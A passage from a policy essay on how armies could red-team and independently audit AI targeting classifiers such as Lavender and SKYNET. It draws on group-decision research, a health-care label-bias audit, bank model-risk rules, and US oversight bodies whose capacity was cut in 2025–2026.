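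Suppose reviewers receive 100 nominations, of which 60 are correct. If a key assumptions check leads them to reject 30 of the 40 wrong ones and 20 of the correct ones, they pass 40 correct and 10 wrong, and precision rises from 60 to 80 percent. If the check only makes them more suspicious, so that they reject half of each group, they pass 30 correct and 20 wrong, and precision stays at 60 percent. A red team that counted only the wrong nominations it stopped would report success in both cases, so it also has to count the correct ones it rejected.

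The other reason is noise, the random variation between analysts judging the same evidence. Structured techniques break a judgment into smaller ones, which agencies assume makes analysts more consistent. Chang and colleagues note that nobody has tested this, and suspect that the extra steps add variation. This matters less for the labels used to build a classifier, because blind relabelling measures the noise directly.

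### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

Researchers have studied the devil's advocate, a group member assigned to argue against the group's view, much more than the key assumptions check. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two of the best-known experiments.

In one experiment, four people sat at a partitioned table and communicated by computer to agree on compensation for a personal injury. The researchers had picked a case in which every participant favoured a low sum, and they scripted all the messages each participant received. In some groups, everyone seemed to agree. In others, one person appeared to argue for a high sum, using the same arguments whether sincere or asked by the experimenter to play devil's advocate. Afterwards, participants who had faced the sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides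 of the case, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in defence of their original position.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether it matters what a devil's advocate really believes. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds while the researchers' accomplice argued from a script. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, opposed to the script, or in agreement with it. Participants thought of more solutions, and more creative ones, only when the dissent was sincere. A devil's advocate did not have this effect, even when the group knew the advocate agreed with the script.

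*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) studied 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. It also found that real disagreement did more than an assigned devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favoured option.

Other research is more favourable to devil's advocacy. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that it led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, later summarised past research the same way. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from fifty years and concluded that the experiments favour devil's advocacy. Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, assessed 12 techniques using a sample of published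 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for three, including devil's advocacy but not the key assumptions check.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers made different comparisons. Schwenk compared devil's advocates with unchallenged experts, while Nemeth mainly compared them with sincere dissenters. An assigned critic can be better than no critic and still worse than a sincere one. The researchers also measured different outcomes. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, and her experiments don't show whether anyone reached a better decision.

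The advocate's instructions probably also matter. Roberto (2012) describes an experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate did much better at solving a mystery than groups without one. The researchers had asked the advocate to question assumptions and probe the others' reasoning. Nemeth's advocates instead argued for a fixed conclusion, which gave the others something to rebut. A key assumptions check is closer to the version Roberto describes, since nobody has to defend the opposite conclusion.

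This suggests choosing red team members who already have doubts. An army could ask analysts to judge a sample of training labels privately, then recruit those who would reject the most. The source who was bothered that Lavender's training data included civil defence workers would have been a good candidate. An official assignment might protect such people, because a junior analyst can say that criticism is her job. But Nemeth's second experiment suggests the assignment could also make her criticism easier to dismiss. She would probably do better to present the criticism as her own view, with a guarantee that she won't lose her post for it.

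Sincere and assigned criticism can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) gave groups of three a series of decisions about dividing money between two alternatives. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate showed less escalation, the tendency to put more into a choice already made.

Nemeth doubts that red teaming can reproduce the effects of sincere dissent, but the critics in her experiments had only arguments to offer. If a red team shows that a classifier flags 30 of 300 journalists, that result is equally strong evidence whoever presents it. A critic's sincerity should therefore matter less when they present test results than when they present arguments, although nobody seems to have tested this with military analysts.

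### The label that hid illness

The best evidence that challenging a label can change a classifier's output comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use software to find patients with complex needs, then offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) audited one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

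The software scored each patient, and the hospital automatically identified those in the top 3 percent for the programme. Black patients at that threshold had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, although the two groups should have been about equally ill.

The cause was the developers' choice of label. They had trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, as a stand-in for need. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. So even an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were.

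Checking the software against its own label, patient cost, would have revealed little wrong, because Black and White patients with the same score later had about the same costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that conventional validity tests would have cleared the software. The reported check on Lavender has the same weakness if staff tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas rather than whether they were lawful targets.

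Obermeyer and colleagues first estimated the size of the bias with a simulation. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. No software could achieve this, because the simulation used information on how ill the patients turned out to be.

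They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table shows what each model's top 3 percent contained.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

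Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. All three labels had seemed reasonable, and the models performed similarly on most measures.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the input data and training process the same but replaced the cost label with one that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

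Human review did very little to fix the problem. Doctors saw extra information about patients who scored above the middle of the range and decided whom to enrol. The patients they enrolled were 19.2 percent Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each score band would have raised the figure to 26.9 percent. The doctors also had to follow eligibility rules, and nobody had asked them to look for a bad label. But officers who review nominations are in much the same position, so an army shouldn't assume they will correct for a bad label.

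### Conditions for a similar audit in targeting

Obermeyer and colleagues could see the scores, the input data, the label and what later happened to each patient. An army has the first three for its own classifier, while an outsider has none of them. The researchers also had records for patients the software had passed over, so they could tell which of them should have replaced patients it selected, but armies know far less about the people they never nominate.

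An auditor may not need every file. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared possible labels in the same health-care case using 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the available data, and reports that a small sample was enough to find the least biased label. In targeting, blind relabelling of a few hundred files could supply the alternative labels for such a comparison.

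The health researchers could also measure need without relying on cost. They used diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory tests, which showed the same pattern across several diseases. Analysts checking a targeting classifier have no comparable test of whether a man commands a rocket unit. Captured rosters come closest, but they cover only some people and may be out of date.

Finally, the manufacturer was willing to repeat the analysis and change its product. In targeting, the best comparison is the changes CENTCOM and Palantir made to Maven after the school strike in Minab. Those changes show that the system's owners can act, but they followed a widely publicised disaster. The death of a mislabelled clerk at home creates much less pressure for change, especially if the army records him as a militant.

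### When the check becomes a ritual

Artner and colleagues warn that structured techniques are unlikely to help if they become box-checking exercises. This is the most serious objection, because a perfunctory check can do harm. Participants who faced Nemeth's devil's advocate ended up defending their first opinion. Similarly, a commander who hears that a red team has examined the classifier may trust it more, even if the examination was only a formality.

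Making the check compulsory doesn't solve this. A 2004 US law required agencies to use structured techniques, yet one in three of the 80 analysts Coulthart surveyed never used them. Analysts who had training and thought the techniques valuable were more likely to use them. Borg concludes that most analysts will use them only with their leaders' support.

A better safeguard is to look at what the checks have changed. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that even if structured techniques improve accuracy only modestly, they leave a record that others can review. If a unit's last twenty checks led to no new label, dropped feature or higher threshold, either the classifier is remarkably good or the checks are a formality. A reviewer could test which is true by secretly adding a fault, such as fifty clerks labelled as fighters, to a test copy of the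 system and seeing whether the red team notices.

### The cost in time

Nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts find structured techniques too slow, especially for work with short deadlines. Advocates replied that using a technique early saves time later in editing and coordination. Coulthart found no statistically significant link between time pressure and analysts' use of the techniques, which is slight evidence that time is not the real obstacle. But a survey of 80 people could easily miss a link, and time pressure in an office is a poor guide to time pressure in a war.

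A more convincing reply is that a red team checks a classifier once for thousands of nominations. Ten people working 12 hours a day for two weeks would spend 1,680 hours, or less than three minutes for each of the 37,000 names that Lavender reportedly produced. The team could also do most of the work in peacetime. By 2021, more than two years before the war in Gaza, Unit 8200 had software for ranking people.

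War still changes what the proxies mean and makes some of the peacetime results obsolete. The army would have to repeat those tests while under attack, and fighters it had not yet nominated could kill people in the meantime. The army could keep using its slower procedure for senior commanders during those weeks, which would reduce the danger of waiting but not remove it.

### Finding the truth after a strike

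A strike often destroys the evidence that would show whether the nomination was correct. The target is dead, his phone is gone, and his relatives have good reason not to talk to the army that killed him. Critics can therefore argue that a key assumptions check will never get the feedback it needs.

The objection is strong against anyone who claims to know a classifier's overall error rate, but a red team can use blind relabelling and the test on doctors and reporters to look for faults without learning whether the people killed were correctly identified. The team can also follow up on people who were nominated but never attacked, though they may differ from those the army did attack.

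Artner and colleagues suggest judging structured techniques on questions that analysts could not answer at the time but that reliable information later settled. In targeting, an army could test the techniques on past cases of men it nominated as targets and later captured. Interrogators might be too quick to call a prisoner a fighter, so people who haven't seen the classifier's score for him should decide his status from documents and independent witnesses.

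Obermeyer and colleagues had several imperfect measures of medical need, all of which showed that Black patients were sicker than their scores indicated. An army likewise may never find out exactly how many civilians its classifier nominated, but it has reason enough to change the label if rosters, prisoners' records and relabelled files all show that the classifier keeps nominating policemen.

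## Can anyone outside the targeting chain contest these choices?

A commander's red team can show that a label is wrong, but the commander can still ignore the finding. American bank regulators faced a similar problem with the statistical models that banks use to approve loans and measure risk. Their answer is a useful standard for anyone who might challenge a classifier that nominates targets.

### Five things a challenger needs

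Two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ask banks for "effective challenge" in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). They define this as critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed, and they say it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has better incentives if she didn't help build the model and won't lose pay by criticising it. She is competent if she understands how models work, and she has influence if her authority, her standing or the support of senior managers makes people act on her findings.

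The regulators also explained that a model's users make poor critics because they seldom object to a result that benefits them. For example, a commander who has to find a hundred targets by evening will complain if the list is too short, but has little reason to complain if it is too long.

In April 2026 the regulators replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It still calls for challenge by people with expertise, independence and the standing to bring about change, but it is explicitly not enforceable. Its principles would fit a classifier like SKYNET's, but it excludes generative AI, which includes language models like Claude.

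Targeting adds two requirements for an outside challenger. The first is access to the training labels, which requires a security clearance and permission, whereas a bank's reviewer can normally see the bank's loan files. The second is the power to halt the classifier's use, because an army can't reverse a strike after a slow review finds the mistake.

### The Pentagon's testers

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the most obvious candidate in the American government to contest these choices. Congress created the office in 1983, after troops received weapons such as the M16 rifle without adequate testing. It reports to the defense secretary and Congress rather than to the managers whose weapons it assesses.

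In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. He wrote in a Department of Defense memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that the office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) later found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

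According to GAO figures in a lawmakers' letter published by Senator Warren (2026), the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173. Each civilian post therefore covered about two programmes before the cuts and almost six afterwards. The office lost fewer people than posts, presumably because some posts had been vacant. Military Times (2025) reported that it had 94 people before the order, which allowed it to keep 46.

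The remaining staff told the GAO that they had to oversee programmes in fields they did not know. That would matter a lot for a classifier, because an expert on missiles might accept SKYNET's low false alarm rate without noticing that the analysts had used the travel patterns they were testing to choose their extra couriers.

New software might also never come under the office's oversight. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track purchasing route. Staff told the GAO they worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid some tests.

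### Rules written for weapons

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that only analyses intelligence and recommends targets. The directive mentions identifying and prioritising potential targets, but as functions of a weapon system. A program that only shows names to an analyst does not fire a weapon, so it does not have to go through the approval process required for some autonomous weapons.

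Legal reviews of weapons have a similar gap. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful, and the United States has its own rule for reviewing weapons. It is debatable whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method". Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose to settle this by extending the directive and making legal reviews of such software mandatory.

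They also want a named individual to be accountable for each attack that involves AI recommendations, and operators to review every nomination carefully at each stage. Those two proposals deal with individual targets, so they would not correct a bad training label. The legal review could catch the bad label, because lawyers would examine the system before anyone used it.

A single review would not be enough. If B.'s account of Lavender is right, officers could have lowered the threshold a week after a lawyer approved the system. An approval would have to specify the definition and the range of thresholds it covers, and lapse if anyone goes outside them.

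In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate lawfully. They argue that the test must include the officers, the interface and the pace of work, because a model that does well on a fixed benchmark may do badly when officers have only seconds to judge each output. This is sensible for the review stage, but it would not reveal a loose definition unless the testers also questioned the labels.

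Military lawyers have clearances and know how the law defines a combatant, so they could question these choices. But they advise a commander who can overrule them, and few are trained in statistics. They also ultimately answer to the defense secretary. Shoker and Dorsey report that Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers during the war on Iran. Lawyers can still object, though doing so probably feels riskier.

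### The Civilian Protection Center

According to the public record, the Pentagon came closest to having a red team for target nominations between 2022 and 2025. Its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm called for red teaming to avoid misidentifying targets. Congress then required the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

The military has used some of this in real operations. CENTCOM put red team analysts into the targeting process for Operation Poseidon Archer, its strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, according to the *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The Center built a map layer for Maven that shows where civilians are.

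The Center had about 40 people in January 2025 and nine by the end of September. The department calls this a reduction of about two-thirds, but by its own figures the cut was more than three-quarters. CENTCOM had 16 specialists and said it needed at least nine, but it had one when the war on Iran began, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

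The commanders had asked Hegseth not to do this. ProPublica reports that he offered them three options: cut 65 percent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. Nine commands chose the 65 percent cut and two asked to keep everything. CENTCOM warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". Commanders usually have reasons to resist a check on their decisions, so their support is good evidence that they found the programme useful.

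In a critique on the Lieber Institute's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* page, an officer objects that parts of the plan, including the part on mistaken identification, apply the habits of counterinsurgency to large wars. Checking each target for days is easier when there are five a week than when there are a thousand a day. The officer still expects most of the plan to be very beneficial. The objection has little force against a one-time check on a classifier's settings.

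The cuts may also have broken the law. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the department might not be complying with the civilian-harm policy that Congress requires. The inspector general recommended a plan to ensure compliance, but the Pentagon's policy chief disagreed that one was needed. ProPublica reports that he had by then proposed a partial revival with 70 people, down from a little under 200. The Army also stopped paying for instructors at its red team school, which it had reopened in 2023.

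Nobody can say whether a full staff would have saved the school in Minab. People whose job was to map schools and clinics would have had a fair chance of spotting it, but the analyst who did notice it could not get the record changed.

### Letting a red team block deployment

*Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic, proposes giving red teams formal authority to block an AI targeting system. Ruzic writes that a programme manager can currently acknowledge a red team's findings, call the risk acceptable and proceed. His main concern is friendly fire. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members.

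Ruzic answers the objection that testing takes too long by arguing that weeks of testing prevent the months of paralysis that follow a disaster. This is convincing when the dead are allies, because their governments can withdraw from the operation, but less so when the dead are civilians. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes an American campaign that was still going five weeks after the strike on the school in Minab.

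A better objection is that the commander, not the red team, would answer for soldiers who die because a veto delayed a tool. The red team would answer only for mistakes it let through, so it would have a reason to block too much. A veto could also make developers hide problems from the team.

In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, Gerber (2026) offers a milder remedy. Gerber served on CENTCOM's red team in 2012 and 2013, when American plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that Bashar al-Assad would soon fall in Syria. The team challenged both assumptions. Planners acknowledged the warnings but had no process for acting on them and no duty to show them to decision-makers. The Afghan government fell in 2021, and Assad kept power until late 2024.

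Gerber would require planners to present a red team's findings to the commander and to record why they set any aside. That would have helped in 2013, but a written reason is a weak safeguard when a commander is short of targets, because it can be as brief as "operational necessity".

One compromise would tie the veto to tests. Before testing, the team and the commander would agree on what counts as failure, such as flagging more than 1 percent of journalists. A failure would halt use automatically. A senior officer could override the halt for a fixed period by signing a statement, with a copy to an inspector outside the command. The bank regulators allow something similar for urgent needs. A bank may use a model before validating it if the bank explains the model's limits to those concerned and considers controls such as restricting its use.

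### What courts have been willing to hear

Ahmad Zaidan, the journalist whom SKYNET scored highly, is one of very few people who have tried to contest a suspected nomination in court. In 2017 he and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria, sued the US government, alleging that it had put them on a kill list.

In 2018 a federal judge dismissed Zaidan's claims. The leaked slides showed that the NSA had scored him, but the judge considered it speculation that the score had put him on a kill list. The judge let Kareem's case continue because Kareem said he had narrowly escaped five air strikes in 2016 and, as a US citizen, he had a right to due process. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and in 2019 the judge dismissed his case too. In 2021 an appeals court held that Kareem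 had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American or aimed at him, since several forces were bombing the places he worked in. It did not rule on the privilege.

No court examined how the government chooses names. A person needs evidence that he is on the list before he can sue, and the government holds that evidence. Zaidan had a leaked NSA slide with his name on it, and almost no one else will have that much evidence.

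In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's High Court required the army to have well-founded information before attacking a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities. It also required a thorough, independent investigation afterwards into how precisely the army had identified the person. Applying that second requirement to Lavender would produce a count of wrong nominations, which nobody outside the army has seen.

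One difficulty is that the court was discussing civilians who take part in hostilities, and the army can argue that members of Hamas's military wing fall outside that category. If they do, whether anyone investigates the army's label depends on the label itself. Another difficulty is that inquiries are slow. In 2002 an Israeli strike on Salah Shehadeh, the head of that wing, killed more than a dozen civilians. More than eight years later, in 2011, a special commission blamed an intelligence failure. Investigating a random sample of strikes would be more practical than investigating every strike.

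### Congress

Congress can write rules, withhold money and demand secret documents. It created the test office and the Center. The law requiring the Center was still in force in May 2026, although the Pentagon had asked Congress to repeal it a year earlier. The senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee told the Army at a hearing, "You are in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

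That confrontation also shows that a law has limited effect when the executive does not carry it out. Congress required the Pentagon to request enough money for the test office's director to perform the job's legal duties. The lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth in August 2026 said that the Pentagon was not doing so, and that it had addressed none of 13 recommendations in an earlier GAO report on weapons testing.

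Congress has a stronger tool in its control of funding, since it could refuse to pay for new versions of a target-nominating classifier until an auditor has seen the classifier's labels and error rates. The GAO would be a plausible auditor because it already examines secret programmes and answers to Congress, but it would need people who know how to test a classifier.

### Suppliers

A company that supplies part of a targeting system understands it well and can refuse to sell it. In early 2026, Anthropic tested how much influence this gives by refusing to drop its objections to the use of Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk in March, the first time an American company had received that label, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

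Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In August a California judge found the designation unlawful, writing that national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a designation made under a different rule. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national-security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

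The Pentagon has a fair point that a private company should not be able to change a military's tools in the middle of a war. Nobody elected the company, and the next supplier might use the same power for worse reasons. But a supplier that could be blacklisted for objecting has a strong incentive to stay quiet.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was a poor test of whether a supplier can contest these choices, because Anthropic's limits concerned surveillance and weapons without human control, not whom a label counts as a combatant or where a threshold is set. Shoker and Dorsey criticise such limits for setting a very low bar. Suppliers can also be replaced. Klare reports that the Pentagon recruited OpenAI and others to take Anthropic's role. Unit 8200 built its own tools, so no supplier could have withdrawn Lavender.

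### Journalists and casualty monitors

Almost everything the public knows about the settings of Lavender and SKYNET came from journalists. They have strong incentives to find mistakes, but they depend on leaks and cannot stop anything.

Casualty monitors can sometimes force an official admission. In its latest casualty report, the Pentagon acknowledges that three American strikes in Yemen in April 2025 killed more than 150 civilians (Human Rights Watch, 2026). But, as in Somalia, monitors usually cannot tell whether a classifier played any part in a death.

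The military could supply that missing link, but it has reduced its ability to do so. The commander of the war on Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026). The Pentagon had stopped paying for a civilian-harm database that could have helped.

### How the candidates score

This table rates the American candidates' power over a classifier's settings as of December 2026. The ratings are judgments, and they don't cover power over a single strike.

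| Candidate | Incentives | Competence | Influence | Access to secrets | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test office | Strong | Reduced by the cuts | Moderate | Good, but short of secure workspace | Weak |
| Military lawyers | Mixed | Strong in law, weak in statistics | Moderate | Good | Weak |
| Civilian Protection Center | Strong | Good, but nine people | Weak | Good | None |
| Courts | Strong | Weak | Strong if they hear a case | Poor in practice | Strong on paper |
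| Congress, with the GAO | Mixed | Moderate | Strong | Good | Strong but slow |
| Suppliers | Weak | Strong | Weak | Partial | Only over their own product |
| Journalists and monitors | Strong | Varies | Moderate | Leaks only | None |

Nobody in the table has all five. Most of the people who understand the software or can see the data lack the power to stop it. The courts have that power but rarely see the evidence.

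### A British model for secret systems

Britain's oversight of surveillance combines judicial approval, access to documents and technical advice. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how intelligence agencies and the police intercept communications and collect data in bulk. Except in urgent cases, the Commissioner or a fellow judge must approve the most intrusive warrants before they take effect. The agencies must by law give the judges the documents they ask for. Because judges are rarely engineers, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 also created a Technology Advisory Panel to advise the Commissioner, first chaired by the statistician Bernard Silverman.

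The panel's scientists explain the technology but only the judges hold a veto, so no one person has to do both jobs well. The system does not cover military targeting, and a judge who approves a warrant is not certifying a classifier's false positive rate.

A version for targeting could have overseers approve the classifier's settings instead of individual strikes. They would review the definition behind the labels, the features, the range of thresholds and the latest error count. These change far less often than targets do, so approval need not delay an attack. If the army wanted a lower threshold at short notice, it would have to ask, and an urgent procedure could let it go ahead before the overseers had reviewed the change.

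American judges would probably not want to review these choices. In April 2026, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and was reluctant to impose "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a conflict, MeriTalk reported. An inspector general or the GAO would fit the American system better, if Congress added a technical panel and the power to suspend a classifier.

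### What an army could show to cleared outsiders

Armies have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A fighter who knows which behaviours the classifier uses as features can avoid them. Training files can reveal which phones an army has tapped and who its informants are. An enemy who knows how the software learns can feed it false data, a risk that Rosen and Anderson-Samways discuss at length.

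These reasons apply to some settings much more than others.

| Item | What an enemy could learn from it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Written definition of "member" | Very little | The public |
| Number of labels by employer | How much the army knows about each organisation | Cleared reviewers |
| Individual training files | Informants and tapped phones | A few cleared reviewers, with sources disguised |
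| Features and weights | How to lower a score | Cleared reviewers |
| Threshold and log of changes | Little, without the features | Cleared reviewers |
| Precision, with sample size and date | How reliable the list is | The public, perhaps after a delay |
| Share of fighters missed | How easy it is to escape | Cleared reviewers |

The ICRC's test and the American one are already public, so an armed group that wants to disguise fighters as ambulance drivers can do so now. This weakens the best argument against publishing the definition, which is that a group could move its fighters into jobs the definition excludes.

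Publishing faults also has a precedent. The law requires the Pentagon's test office to produce an unclassified annual report for Congress, even though a list of weapons' defects would interest any enemy. In July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of these reports, which the Pentagon said was meant to strengthen operational security. More than two weeks later, the watchdog group POGO found that anyone with the addresses could still get the files from the same website. Removing only the links would hinder a citizen or a congressional aide more than a foreign intelligence service.

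Cleared outsiders are vulnerable because the institution they criticise can often withdraw their clearance or stop answering their questions. Britain addresses this with a legal duty to hand over documents. The reviewers would also need a budget and staff that the defence ministry cannot cut. The Pentagon reduced the Civilian Protection Center to nine people, although American law still required the center to perform all of its duties.
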